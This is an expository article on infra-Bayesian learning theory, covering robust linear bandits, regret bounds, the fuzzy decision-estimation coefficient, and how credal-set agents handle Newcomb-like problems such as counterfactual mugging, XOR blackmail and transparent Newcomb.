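The residents want a fixed amount of leisure on average, but they choose between the beach and the cinema for reasons that are hard to predict, including the weather, the films showing and the lights. A hypothesis therefore specifies the average number of trips on the cross road and the average combined number of trips to the beach and the cinema. It leaves the split between beach and cinema to nature.

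Suppose the residents make 600 trips a day, the cross road carries 300, and each pair of lights repeats every 60 seconds. A driver who is equally likely to arrive at any moment has probability *x*/60 of meeting a red light that lasts *x* seconds, and then waits *x*/2 seconds on average. In the first row of the table, every driver faces a red light of 30 seconds. In the second, residents face 20 seconds of red on the way to the beach and 40 on the way to the cinema.

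| Red light for residents | Total wait if all go to the beach | Total wait if all go to the cinema |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds on both roads | 9,000 seconds | 9,000 seconds |
| 20 on the beach road, 40 on the cinema road | 7,000 seconds | 13,000 seconds |

Equal lights are the maximin choice for this cycle length. The program can find them once it has learned the two averages, without having to predict where people will go.

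Kosoy argues that neither of the usual bandit models fits this problem. In a stochastic bandit, each arm has a fixed reward distribution, but here the traffic changes from day to day. An adversarial bandit allows such changes, but with infinitely many arms, the reward must depend regularly on the arm. That condition could fail here, because drivers might suddenly change their route when a red light exceeds some length. Kosoy requires only that the *set* of possible distributions depend regularly on the arm.

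### The IUCB algorithm

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (for "imprecise upper confidence bound"), follows the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. It keeps a *confidence set* of hypotheses that the evidence has not ruled out and repeats these steps:

1. Find the hypothesis in the confidence set with the highest maximin value, and choose the arm that is best under it.
2. Play that arm again and again, keeping the average of the outcomes, until the average is informative enough to shrink the confidence set substantially.
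3. Discard every hypothesis that the average contradicts by more than chance could plausibly explain. The margin shrinks as one over the square root of the number of plays.

The true hypothesis almost certainly stays in the confidence set, so the optimistic hypothesis's maximin value is at least as high as the true one's. If the optimistic hypothesis allows the average outcome, the agent earns at least that hypothesis's maximin value and has no regret, even if the hypothesis is false. If the agent earns noticeably less, the average outcome must lie outside what the hypothesis allows, which is evidence against it. The agent therefore loses reward only while it gains information, and such information can shrink the confidence set only a limited number of times.

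Up to logarithmic factors, the regret over N rounds is at most of order

R × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √N / S

plus a term that hardly grows with N. D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and D_W is the number of independent linear equations that a hypothesis imposes on the average outcome. Because the total grows as √N, the regret per round halves when the number of rounds quadruples. Ordinary linear bandits, in which the expected reward is a linear function of the arm, are a special case, and known lower bounds for them rule out anything better than √N in general.

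Regret grows only logarithmically if the class has a positive *gap*. Suppose the agent follows an optimistic but false hypothesis to an arm that is not the best under the true one. The gap *g* is the smallest distance, over all such cases, between the average outcomes that the two hypotheses allow for that arm. When it is positive, nature cannot disguise the mistake, because no average outcome fits both hypotheses. The regret is then of order

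R² × D_Z⁴ × D_W^(5/3) × ln N / (S² × g)

again with some logarithmic factors left out. When N rises from 10,000 to a million, √N grows tenfold and ln N by only half. But the factor in front is larger, so the logarithmic bound may become the smaller of the two only after many rounds.

### What S and R measure

S measures how sharply a hypothesis's equations cut across the space of outcomes. Suppose the possible outcomes form a disc of radius 1, and a hypothesis requires the average outcome to lie on a horizontal line at height *h*. The allowed averages are the part of the line inside the disc, which has half-length √(1 − h²). At *h* = 0, an error of 0.01 in the height hardly changes the half-length. At *h* = 0.99, the line is nearly tangent to the disc's edge, and lowering it to 0.98 increases the half-length from 0.14 to 0.20. If the reward depends on the horizontal position, this small error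 in the height causes a much larger error in the worst-case reward.

S is the sine of the angle at which the line meets the edge. It is 1 for the line through the centre, 0.14 at *h* = 0.99 and 0 for a tangent. The general definition uses points that satisfy the equations but lie outside the outcome space. S is the smallest ratio, over all such points, arms and hypotheses, of a point's distance from the outcome space to its distance from the allowed outcomes.

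R is the largest size of any hypothesis, in a norm based on how strongly the hypothesis's equations respond to changes in the outcome. Appel and Kosoy describe it as a generalised *condition number*, which in numerical analysis measures how much a calculation can magnify errors. When R is large, a difference between hypotheses that matters greatly for one arm may barely affect the outcomes of another, so the agent can play many arms and learn almost nothing about which is best.

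Both parameters are fairly small in many natural cases. Kosoy gives the example of a doctor who adjusts the doses of several drugs each month for a patient with three possible symptoms. For two of the symptoms, studies give a formula for the probabilities, with unknown constants that vary by patient. The third symptom is too poorly understood to model. Kosoy's general results give S = 1 and R at most 12 for this problem.

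Her lower bounds show that a regret bound cannot simply drop S and R. In one family of problems with a single equation and two-dimensional hypotheses, R is about a million, and every algorithm's regret over 10,000 rounds is proportional to the number of rounds.

She also explains why her hypotheses use equations rather than inequalities. In a family of problems where the arms form a sphere in D dimensions and the hypotheses approach simple inequalities, regret grows at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)). This is about N^0.78 for D = 10 and N^0.98 for D = 100, so no single exponent below 1 works for every dimension. An agent with only a few arms can still handle inequalities, such as "this lever gives a seed at least 60 per cent of the time", with an ordinary adversarial bandit algorithm, because the best arm in hindsight always does at least as well as the maximin value.

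### A measure of difficulty for any class

Appel and Kosoy extend the analysis from linear equations to any class of models that assign a credal set over outcomes to each action. They adapt the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for models with one distribution per action. The coefficient measures how much reward an agent may have to give up while the evidence is still too weak to distinguish the models.

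For this they need a distance between sets, and they use one that runs in only one direction:

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν)

Suppose Ψ contains the coins whose probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.5, and Φ those between 0.3 and 0.7. If D is the difference in the probability of heads, the distance from Ψ to Φ is 0, because every coin in Ψ is also in Φ. The distance from Φ to Ψ is 0.2, because the coin in Φ farthest from Ψ has probability 0.7 and the nearest coin in Ψ has probability 0.5. This asymmetry reflects the fact that outcomes that agree with the agent's predictions can never refute a model whose set contains those predictions.

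Let M̄ be the agent's current predictions for each action, H the class of models, and f^M(a) the worst-case expected reward of action *a* under model M. The *fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient* is

dec_ε(H, M̄) = min over p, max over μ of E[max f^M − f^M̄(a)]

subject to E[D²(M̄(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε²

The agent chooses *p*, a probability distribution over actions. An imaginary opponent then chooses μ, which gives the models weights that may add up to less than one. The opponent wants models with high maximin values, so that the agent appears to be missing a lot on average, but the models' average squared distance from the predictions may not exceed ε². Both averages use *p* and μ. Appel and Kosoy use *Hellinger distance*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. The coefficient is called fuzzy because a model at twice the permitted squared distance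 still counts, with half the weight.

For example, a bird might predict that each lever gives a seed with probability 0.5. Under one of its two models, the left lever gives a seed with probability at least 0.9 and the right lever's probability is unrestricted. The other model is the same with the levers swapped. The squared Hellinger distance between probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 is about 0.106. If the bird always presses left, it never tests the model about the right lever, so the opponent can give that model full weight, and the coefficient's inner maximum is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the bird presses each lever half the time, each model's average squared distance from the bird's prediction is 0.053. With ε = 0.1, the models' combined weight is then at most 0.01 / 0.053, or 0.19, and the maximum falls to about 0.076. No other mixture of presses gives a lower value.

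### A prediction market as estimator

The agent also needs a way to make the predictions M̄. Appel and Kosoy use a simulated prediction market like the one in Kosoy's 2017 forecaster, with one bettor for each model. The market sets odds that keep the bettors' total wealth the same whatever the outcome, and the agent uses these odds as its predictions.

The bettor for a true model therefore cannot go on profiting from wrong odds, which limits how wrong they can be. The total squared error against any true model is at most

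ln(2|H| / δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where |H| is the number of models. For 1,000 models and δ = 0.01 this is 12.2, however long the agent runs. The bound closely resembles the ln(1/*w*) bound for Bayesian forecasters, but it requires only that some model's sets contain the true distributions.

An agent can have accurate predictions in this sense and still make bad decisions. Suppose a true model gives an arm an expected reward of at least 0.7, the arm's actual average reward is 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the model, so its error is zero, but the agent keeps overestimating the reward. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the market overestimates the reward. This limits the total overestimate to about 470 over 10,000 rounds with δ = 0.01, or less than 0.05 a round on average.

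For infinite classes, one can choose a finite number of models such that every model in the class is close to one of them, then widen the chosen models' sets slightly. A widened set close to a true one contains it and is therefore true, whereas an ordinary hypothesis that is only close to the truth is still false.

### Upper and lower bounds

In every round, the agent computes the distribution *p* that solves the minimisation for its current predictions and draws its action from it. Let β be the bound on the estimator's total squared error, α the bound on its total overestimate, and ε = √(β/T). The regret against any true model is then at most

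2T × dec_ε(H) + α + 2Tδ

where dec_ε(H) is the coefficient for the least favourable predictions. As T grows, ε shrinks, so the rate at which the coefficient falls determines how fast regret grows. Leaving out estimation error and logarithms, Appel and Kosoy's theorems give these orders of growth.

| Coefficient falls like | Their algorithm's regret is at most | Any algorithm's regret is at least |
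|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | No bound from their theorem |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

The upper and lower bounds don't match, and the lower bound is much weaker than its counterpart for ordinary models. Together they still show when learning is possible, if that means regret growing no faster than some power of T below 1. An algorithm can achieve this if the coefficient falls at least as fast as some positive power of ε and the estimation errors grow more slowly than T. No algorithm can achieve it if the coefficient falls more slowly than every positive power of ε.

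Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to supra-MDPs with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent plays T episodes of H steps each. Let S now stand for the number of states and A for the number of actions. Up to logarithms, their regret bound and the earlier one by Tian and colleagues are

new: H × √(S³AT)

earlier: H² × (SAT²)^(1/3)

The new bound grows more slowly than the old one with the number of episodes T, but faster with the number of states S. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds S⁷A/H⁶. With S = 10 states, A = 4 actions and H = 10 steps, this threshold is only 40 episodes.

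This comparison overstates the new bound's advantage. Appel and Kosoy assume that nature can always hold the expected reward for the rest of an episode to at most 1, while the earlier work allows a reward of up to 1 at every step. This difference accounts for one factor of H. Without that factor, the crossover is at S⁷A episodes, or 40 million in the example. The new bound also exceeds the total reward at stake, and so guarantees nothing, until about 400,000 episodes. The improvement therefore matters mainly for very long runs or very few states.

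Appel and Kosoy call the linear bandits of Kosoy's thesis *robust linear bandits*. The regret bound for these now grows in proportion to Z, the dimension of the space of hypotheses, whereas the earlier bound grew as Z². This matches the best possible dependence on dimension for ordinary linear bandits.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, strengthen the benchmark as well. They study games in which the opponent moves at the same time as the agent and the agent never sees the opponent's actions. Their benchmark is a maximin value in which the opponent may use only the strategies that it actually used in some episode. Against an opponent that never changes its strategy, the benchmark is the best response to that strategy, so an agent that tossed coins against a predictable opponent would have high regret. Over K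 episodes, their algorithm's regret is at most of order

H^(3/2) × S × √(AK)

up to logarithms. One can't compare this directly with Appel and Kosoy's bound, because S here counts the states at all steps together and an episode's total reward can be as high as H.

They also explain why an earlier method, which learns separately at each step of the game, could not achieve √K regret. Suppose a state at the second step gives a reward of 1 in the first 990,000 episodes and 0 in the last 10,000. A running average for that state never falls below 0.99, so the part of the algorithm that chooses the first action overestimates the state's total reward over the last 10,000 episodes by at least 9,900. Discounting old observations faster reduces this error but makes the estimates noisier. Liu and colleagues prove that, for one version of the method, even the best compromise has regret of order K^(2/3).

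### The cost of computation

These bounds concern how many rounds an agent needs, and most of the algorithms behind them would take far too long to run. Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Kosoy's analysis of IUCB does not consider computing time. Liu and colleagues' algorithm maintains a weight for each of up to (HK + 1)^S candidate tables of future losses. With 10 steps, 1,000 episodes and 20 states, that is about 10^80 tables.

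Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give the first fast algorithm for a class of robust linear bandits. Its running time is polynomial in the number of rounds T and the length of the problem's description. Its regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible dependence on T. The arms and the outcomes must each form a ball, the reward must be linear in both, and each hypothesis must consist of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome. The solution set of these equations must also not be nearly tangent to the ball of outcomes, so S must again be bounded away from zero.

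A simpler version of the algorithm shows how to avoid searching through hypotheses. It keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arm and average outcome observed so far. If the ellipsoid contains no possible outcome for some arm, the agent tries that arm. Otherwise, it chooses the arm with the highest worst-case reward over the outcomes in the ellipsoid. It plays the arm for a block of *n* rounds, averages the outcomes, and stretches the ellipsoid if the average falls outside it.

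The ellipsoid starts small, so the agent initially considers too few outcomes and its worst-case values are too high. This makes it optimistic, as in IUCB. Each stretch enlarges the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so only about log *n* stretches are possible, and each adds at most one block's worth of regret. Noise in the averages adds about T/√*n* in total. Blocks of *n* = T^(2/3) rounds balance these two sources of regret and give a total of order T^(2/3), which the full algorithm improves to √T.

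Kosoy and Pathak require an efficient learner's regret to grow no faster than T raised to some fixed power below 1. Without a required rate, a slow algorithm could count as efficient by delaying its long calculations until enough rounds had passed for the computing time to be polynomial in the number of rounds. They report that several small generalisations of their problem are NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for linear robust bandits in general is unlikely.

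For problems with states, a polynomial-time algorithm exists if the agent can see its opponent's actions, but Appel and Kosoy consider that assumption unnatural when the opponent represents the parts of the world the agent cannot model. They leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √T regret without this assumption. Liu and colleagues leave the same question open for their stronger benchmark.

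## Newcomb-like problems, where the world responds to the agent's policy

The environments described so far respond only to what the agent does. A good predictor can also respond to what the agent *would* do, but the definition of an environment rules this out. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, Omega, here a perfect predictor, puts the $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicts one-boxing.

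### Causal, evidential and updateless agents

An agent that follows *causal decision theory* considers only what its action causes. The contents of box B are already fixed, so an agent that thinks the box is full with probability *p* values one-boxing at 1,000,000*p* and two-boxing at 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. It takes both boxes whatever *p* is, and finds box B empty.

An agent that follows *evidential decision theory* chooses the action with the highest expected utility, conditional on choosing that action. One-boxing is conclusive evidence that box B is full, although it doesn't cause the box to be full. The agent therefore expects $1,000,000 from one-boxing and $1,000 from two-boxing, so it one-boxes. It would do the same if Omega were right only 99 per cent of the time, because the two values would then be $990,000 and $11,000.

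Under *updateless decision theory*, an agent chooses a whole policy from its point of view before any observation, then follows it whatever it observes. The agent considers everything that depends on the policy, including other people's predictions of it. A policy of one-boxing comes with a full box and one of two-boxing with an empty box, so an updateless agent one-boxes. *Functional decision theory*, a close relative proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, leads to the same choices in all the problems below.

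These theories also disagree about what counts as a good choice. A causal theorist can accept that one-boxers end up richer, but reply that Omega is rewarding a disposition and that taking both boxes is still better once Omega has filled the box or left it empty. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee report that a decision theorist chose to publish, argues that functional decision theory is wrong and explains why it has struggled to gain acceptance in academic philosophy. Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* calls a policy *optimal* if it has the highest expected reward when Omega's predictions depend on the policy, which makes the updateless agent right by definition.

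### What an ordinary environment leaves out

An ordinary environment can imitate the original Newcomb's problem. The agent sees what is in box B only after choosing, so an environment that pays $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing produces the same histories. Kosoy notes that a standard reinforcement learner playing the game repeatedly learns to one-box.

The imitation fails when a payoff depends on what the agent would have done in another branch. In *counterfactual mugging*, Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Agents that would pay get $4,950 on average, and agents that would refuse get nothing.

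When the coin lands tails, the agent has done nothing that reveals whether it would have paid. In a single round, an ordinary environment must therefore give payers and refusers the same chance of receiving the $10,000. Whatever that chance is, refusing looks better by $50 on average. Kosoy argues that standard reinforcement learners generally fail to converge to the best reward in repeated games of this kind.

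### The Nirvana construction

Kosoy and Appel found a way to express a predictor using only ordinary environments, which they called the Nirvana trick. It has three steps:

1. For each policy, write down an environment in which Omega has already predicted that policy and acted on the prediction.
2. Put all these environments into one hypothesis, without assigning probabilities to them.
3. If the agent ever takes an action that contradicts the prediction, send it to "Nirvana", where it receives infinite reward.

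Murphy, an imaginary adversary, knows the agent's policy and chooses the environment where that policy has the lowest expected reward. If the agent's actions showed a prediction to be wrong, the agent would receive infinite reward, so Murphy avoids environments where this would happen. The policy therefore influences which environment the agent faces, even though each environment responds only to the agent's actions.

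Without the third step, the agent would two-box, because two-boxing would guarantee $1,000, while one-boxing would be worth $0 in the worst case, where the predictor has predicted two-boxing. With the third step, the values are as follows.

| Agent's policy | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

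The construction requires deterministic policies. An agent that one-boxed with probability one half would contradict the prediction half the time, whichever prediction was made. Its expected reward would therefore be infinite in both environments, and it would prefer tossing a coin to any definite choice.

Kosoy and Appel also considered a finite version, in which the agent receives the highest possible reward at every step after a contradiction. They found this version more elegant and closer to learning theory, but it covers fewer problems. They planned to develop the infinite version until it could represent any policy-dependent problem, even if that made the mathematics somewhat ugly.

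One critic called the infinite reward an artificial intervention. The critic argued that if the purpose is to ignore wrong predictions, they could be crossed out directly instead of being given an infinite value so that the worst case excludes them. On this view, the construction only restates the assumption that Omega is always right, and infra-Bayesianism contributes nothing to the answer.

This is largely fair for Newcomb's problem alone, because an evidential agent that gives wrong predictions zero probability reaches the same answer by the same comparison. The choice of infinity is also partly a convention. When Shah asked, Kosoy agreed that an agent that assumed the best case and received infinitely negative reward for a wrong prediction would behave the same way in Newcomb's problem.

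Appel later wrote that the trick had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to a natural consequence of the mathematics. One can start with a hypothesis that describes the whole world from outside, including the agent's behaviour, and then update it on the agent having a particular policy. If the update gives full reward to the worlds it rules out, those worlds play the role of Nirvana. Kosoy replied to the critic that a more general form of the theory does not need the trick, because it lets the probability of a contradiction disappear.

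### Missing probability

Gelb develops this second approach. A *contribution* is like a probability distribution, but its probabilities may add up to less than one. One can interpret the missing part as the probability of a logical contradiction, such as a perfect predictor being wrong. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a contribution θ with total probability λ gives a policy the value

(sum over outcomes of θ(outcome) × reward) + (1 − λ)

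The missing probability therefore counts as the best possible outcome. In the terms used earlier, this is an a-measure whose scale and constant add to one. Gelb works with losses, so missing probability adds no loss and needs no constant.

A *supracontribution* is a closed, convex set of contributions that also contains every smaller contribution. These smaller contributions do not affect the worst case, because removing probability never lowers the value. A distribution's degree of membership in this fuzzy set is the largest fraction by which one can multiply it and stay in the set. A commenter on Gelb's post pointed out that contributions correspond exactly to the weighted probability measures that Joe Halpern has studied. Halpern and Samantha Leung use them to minimise weighted regret, while infra-Bayesianism uses them for weighted maximin. Kosoy prefers maximin because she thinks their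 kind of regret minimisation does not combine well with learning.

To model a predictor, Gelb uses a *fuzzy supra-POMDP*, a process with hidden states whose transitions lead to supracontributions. The hidden state consists of the policy that Omega has predicted and the observations so far. The process works as follows:

- At the start of each episode, nature may choose any policy as the prediction.
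- If the agent's action agrees with the prediction, the next observation follows the rules of the problem for the predicted policy.
- If the action contradicts the prediction, all the probability of that history disappears.
- At the end of the episode, nature chooses a new prediction.

In Newcomb's problem, this again makes one-boxing worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. The contradiction now counts as the best payoff in the problem instead of an infinite one.

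### Paying the mugger and refusing the blackmailer

In counterfactual mugging, suppose the agent would pay but the prediction is that it would refuse. On tails, Omega gives it nothing. On heads, the agent pays, which contradicts the prediction, so half the probability disappears and counts as the best payoff, $10,000. The policy is worth 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 0 = $5,000 under this false prediction, slightly more than the $4,950 under the true one. Murphy therefore chooses the true prediction.

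The other problem, *XOR blackmail*, separates evidential from updateless agents. An agent's house has a 1 per cent chance of a termite infestation, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict what the agent will do. The blackmailer writes a letter saying that either there are no termites and the agent will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the agent will not pay. The blackmailer sends the letter only if it is true.

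An evidential agent that receives the letter pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. But the agent's policy affects only when it receives the letter, not whether the house has termites. An agent that pays receives the letter in the 99 per cent of cases without termites, while one that refuses receives it in the 1 per cent of cases with them. The agent that pays loses $10,990 on average (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000), and the one that refuses loses $10,000.

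The infra-Bayesian values for both problems are:

| Policy | Nature predicts paying | Nature predicts refusing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging: pay | $4,950 | $5,000 | $4,950 |
| Mugging: refuse | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Blackmail: pay | −$10,990 | $0 | −$10,990 |
| Blackmail: refuse | −$10,000 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |

The agent pays the mugger and refuses the blackmailer, and both choices are optimal. The table also shows why a false prediction cannot raise a refuser's average loss above $10,000. If nature predicts that the agent will pay, the letter arrives with probability 0.99, the agent refuses, and that probability disappears. The remaining 0.01 is the probability of termites without a letter, which gives the same average loss of $10,000.

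### The transparent boxes

The construction fails in a version of Newcomb's problem where box B is also transparent, so the agent sees whether it is full before choosing. As in Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, Omega fills box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full. Suppose first that Omega predicts perfectly.

A policy must specify what the agent does if it sees that box B is full and what it does if it sees that box B is empty. Both policies that one-box on seeing it full earn $1,000,000, because Omega fills the box. An agent that would two-box on seeing it full finds it empty, and then gets $1,000 if it takes both boxes or nothing if it takes only box B. The fuzzy supra-POMDP gives different values.

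| Policy (if empty, if full) | Predicts one-boxing if full | Predicts one-box if empty, two-box if full | Predicts always two-boxing | Worst case | True payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box, one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | Contradiction | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| One-box, two-box | Contradiction | $0 | Contradiction | $0 | $0 |
| Two-box, one-box | $1,000,000 | Contradiction | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
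| Two-box, two-box | Contradiction | Contradiction | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In the third row, the agent would one-box on seeing a full box, but nature falsely predicts that it would two-box and leaves the box empty. On seeing the empty box, the agent takes both boxes, as nature predicted, and gets $1,000. It never sees a full box, so its actions never contradict the false prediction.

The infra-Bayesian agent therefore values the third and fourth policies equally, at $1,000. It always expects an empty box, so it has no reason to prefer one response to a full box over another. If it happens to choose the third policy, the real Omega will give it $1,000,000, but if it chooses the fourth, it gets only $1,000. Setting the reward for contradictions to infinity in the simple construction doesn't help, because no contradiction occurs.

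Transparency alone does not cause the failure, since infra-Bayesian theory finds the optimal policy in another transparent version. In that version, Omega leaves box B empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing it empty. The optimal policy is to one-box if the box is empty and two-box if it is full, which earns $1,001,000. The theory finds this policy because if Omega wrongly predicted that the agent would two-box on seeing an empty box, it would leave the box empty, and the agent would then one-box and expose the error.

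### Pseudocausality

The condition that separates these two versions is *pseudocausality*. Let C(π\*) be the set of all histories in which every action is the one that policy π\* would take, whatever the observations are. A problem satisfies pseudocausality if it has an optimal policy π\* such that

every policy whose possible histories all lie in C(π\*) is also optimal.

A policy's possible histories are those with positive probability when Omega predicts that policy correctly. The condition requires any policy worse than π\* to take an action that π\* would not take in at least one of its possible histories. If the agent follows π\* but Omega predicts a worse policy, the agent then has some chance of contradicting the prediction.

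Newcomb's problem satisfies the condition, since a two-boxer's only possible history contains an action that a one-boxer never takes. The transparent problem that depends on the full box does not. It has two optimal policies, and the definition fails for each:

- If π\* always one-boxes, compare it with the policy that one-boxes if the box is empty and two-boxes if it is full. The second policy's only possible history is an empty box, one-boxing and $0. An agent following π\* would also have one-boxed there, but the second policy is not optimal.
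- If π\* two-boxes on an empty box and one-boxes on a full one, compare it with always two-boxing. The only possible history of the second policy is an empty box, two-boxing and $1,000. π\* would have taken the same action, but always two-boxing is not optimal.

Both inferior policies differ from π\* only in what they do with a full box, which an agent following them never sees.

### A predictor that sometimes errs

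A little noise restores pseudocausality. Arbital allows for an Omega that is right about 99 per cent of the time. In Gelb's noisy version, Omega fills the box with a small probability ε, here 0.01, even when it predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing the box full.

If the agent would one-box on a full box but nature predicts that it would always two-box, the box is empty with probability 0.99 and the agent gets $1,000. With probability 0.01, the box is full, the agent one-boxes and the contradiction removes that probability. The best payoff is now $1,001,000, for taking both boxes when box B is full, so the policy is worth

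0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000

Always two-boxing is worth the same, because an agent that two-boxes receives $1,001,000 when Omega errs. In a single episode, the infra-Bayesian agent is still indifferent.

Repeating the game breaks the tie. Each episode in which nature makes the false prediction multiplies the remaining probability by 0.99, so 300 such episodes leave only about 5 per cent. The lost 95 per cent counts as the best payoff in every episode of the run. Nature can mix false predictions with correct ones, but after about a hundred false predictions, another would raise the agent's worst-case value. A hundred bad episodes hardly affect the average over a long run.

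| Number of episodes | Worst-case average: two-box if empty, one-box if full | Worst-case average: always two-box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| 100 | $635,000 | $11,000 |
| 1,000 | $964,000 | $11,000 |
| 10,000 | $997,000 | $11,000 |
| 100,000 | $1,000,000 | $11,000 |

With more than about 99,000 episodes, even one false prediction would no longer lower the agent's value. The number of episodes needed depends on the noise ε, since nature can lower the agent's value by making about 1/ε false predictions. If ε were one in a million, the agent would need far longer runs before the difference between the two policies became large. If contradictions gave infinite reward, one episode would be enough, because any chance of exposing a false prediction would make the agent's expected reward infinite.

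### What the theorem guarantees

Gelb proves that this works for every pseudocausal problem. Each episode must have a fixed number of steps, the possible observations must be finite in number, and rewards must be bounded. The agent faces the problem in an endless series of episodes with discount γ. If the problem satisfies pseudocausality, then as γ approaches 1:

- The highest worst-case value in the fuzzy supra-POMDP approaches the highest expected reward in the actual problem.
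- Any family of policies that becomes optimal for the supra-POMDP also becomes optimal for the actual problem.

One half of the proof relies on Nature always being able to choose the correct prediction. A policy's worst-case value is therefore never higher than its true value, so the agent gets at least that worst-case value in the actual problem. The second statement then follows from the first.

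For the other half, suppose the agent follows π\* in every episode. If nature's choice removes no probability, every resulting history agrees with π\*. By pseudocausality, the predicted policy is then optimal, so the agent gets at least the optimal reward. Any choice that gives the agent less must therefore remove some probability. Nature has only finitely many choices that matter in an episode, so for some *q* below 1, each harmful choice leaves at most a fraction *q* of the probability. After *m* harmful episodes, at most q^m remains. The harm is negligible over a long horizon if *m* is small, and it affects almost no probability if *m* is large. In the noisy transparent problem, *q* is 0.99.

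The theorem concerns an agent whose only hypothesis is the right supra-POMDP. A learning agent has many hypotheses, but if the right supra-POMDP is one of them, low regret on it still requires close to optimal behaviour. Gelb concludes that a learner with low regret must converge to one-boxing in the repeated Newcomb's problem and to refusing to pay in the repeated XOR blackmail. The theorem gives no guarantee for a problem that the agent faces only once.

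The next table compares the choices in all six problems. The two noiseless transparent problems are labelled by the case that Omega's prediction concerns.

| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Updateless | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two-box | One-box | One-box | One-box |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
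| Transparent, empty box | Two-box | Undefined if empty | One-box if empty, two-box if full | One-box if empty, two-box if full |
| Transparent, full box | Two-box | Undefined if full | One-box if full | Two-box if empty, indifferent if full |
| Transparent, full box, with noise | Two-box | Two-box | One-box if full | One-box if full, over enough episodes |

Evidential theory is undefined in two cases because it would have to condition on an event of probability zero. If a perfect Omega fills the box only for one-boxers and the agent sees a full box, two-boxing has probability zero and therefore no conditional expected utility. Noise removes this problem, and the evidential agent then two-boxes, since it can already see what is in the box. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* discusses whether such an agent could commit to one-boxing. It would have to understand the situation fully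 and have a chance to commit before seeing the boxes.

### Whether failing without noise is a fault

Kosoy leans towards the view that we should not expect agents to succeed in problems that violate pseudocausality. In such problems, the optimal policy may have to specify what the agent does after an observation that the agent's hypothesis rules out. A learning agent that makes such an observation should discard the hypothesis and act on its remaining ones, so it has no reason to keep following a policy that made sense only under the discarded hypothesis.

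Kosoy connects this with an older question about which decision problems are fair. Anyone can invent a problem that rewards a silly procedure, such as choosing the option that comes first alphabetically, and failing at it does not make an agent irrational. Yudkowsky used that example to argue that decision theory needs a criterion of fairness. Kosoy proposes that the criterion should include pseudocausality, because she considers learnability important enough to give up some consistency between an agent's plans and its later actions.

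The critic of the Nirvana trick replied that he expected learning agents to solve such problems despite the difficulty. Kosoy suspected that an impossibility theorem rules this out in general, but did not have one. In the repeated transparent problem, trial and error over whole policies would work. An agent that switched to one-boxing on full boxes would start finding the box full, because Omega responds to its policy in each episode. Any impossibility result must therefore concern a wider class of problems or a more demanding kind of learning. Kosoy thinks blind trial and error over policies misses the point, since an agent should be able to exploit regularities in the world.

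Her physicalist version of the theory has a different limit. She said that a physicalist agent would one-box in a straightforward version of the repeated full-box problem but would differ from an updateless agent in other cases. In one, the agent presses button A or button B and then plays Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the box only if the agent would one-box whichever button it pressed. An updateless agent one-boxes, but the physicalist agent might two-box because it may regard a version of itself that pressed the other button as "not really me" and therefore unpredictable.

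### Would an updateless Bayesian do as well?

Most of these examples compare infra-Bayesianism with causal or evidential decision theory. One reader asked why a Bayesian should not adopt updateless decision theory instead. If the agent knows the problem exactly, updateless decision theory does at least as well as infra-Bayesianism, and it does better in the noiseless transparent problem. So the table by itself is not a reason to replace single distributions with sets.

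Kosoy replied to the critic that causal and evidential decision theory are both "too toyish" because they assume that the agent already knows how the world works. She thinks Newcomb-like problems matter because they expose failures in formal theories of agency, and that reinforcement learning is the theory to test. A standard reinforcement learner's hypotheses contain no predictors, so it cannot learn to pay the mugger for the right reason.

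A Bayesian agent could include predictors in its hypotheses. Each hypothesis would then give a distribution over histories for every policy, and the agent would choose the policy with the highest expected reward under its prior. Gelb's proof that Bayes-optimal policies learn every learnable countable class uses only each policy's expected reward under each hypothesis, so it still works when the environment responds to what the policy would do in other situations. This updateless agent can therefore learn the true problem if that problem is among its hypotheses and the class is learnable.

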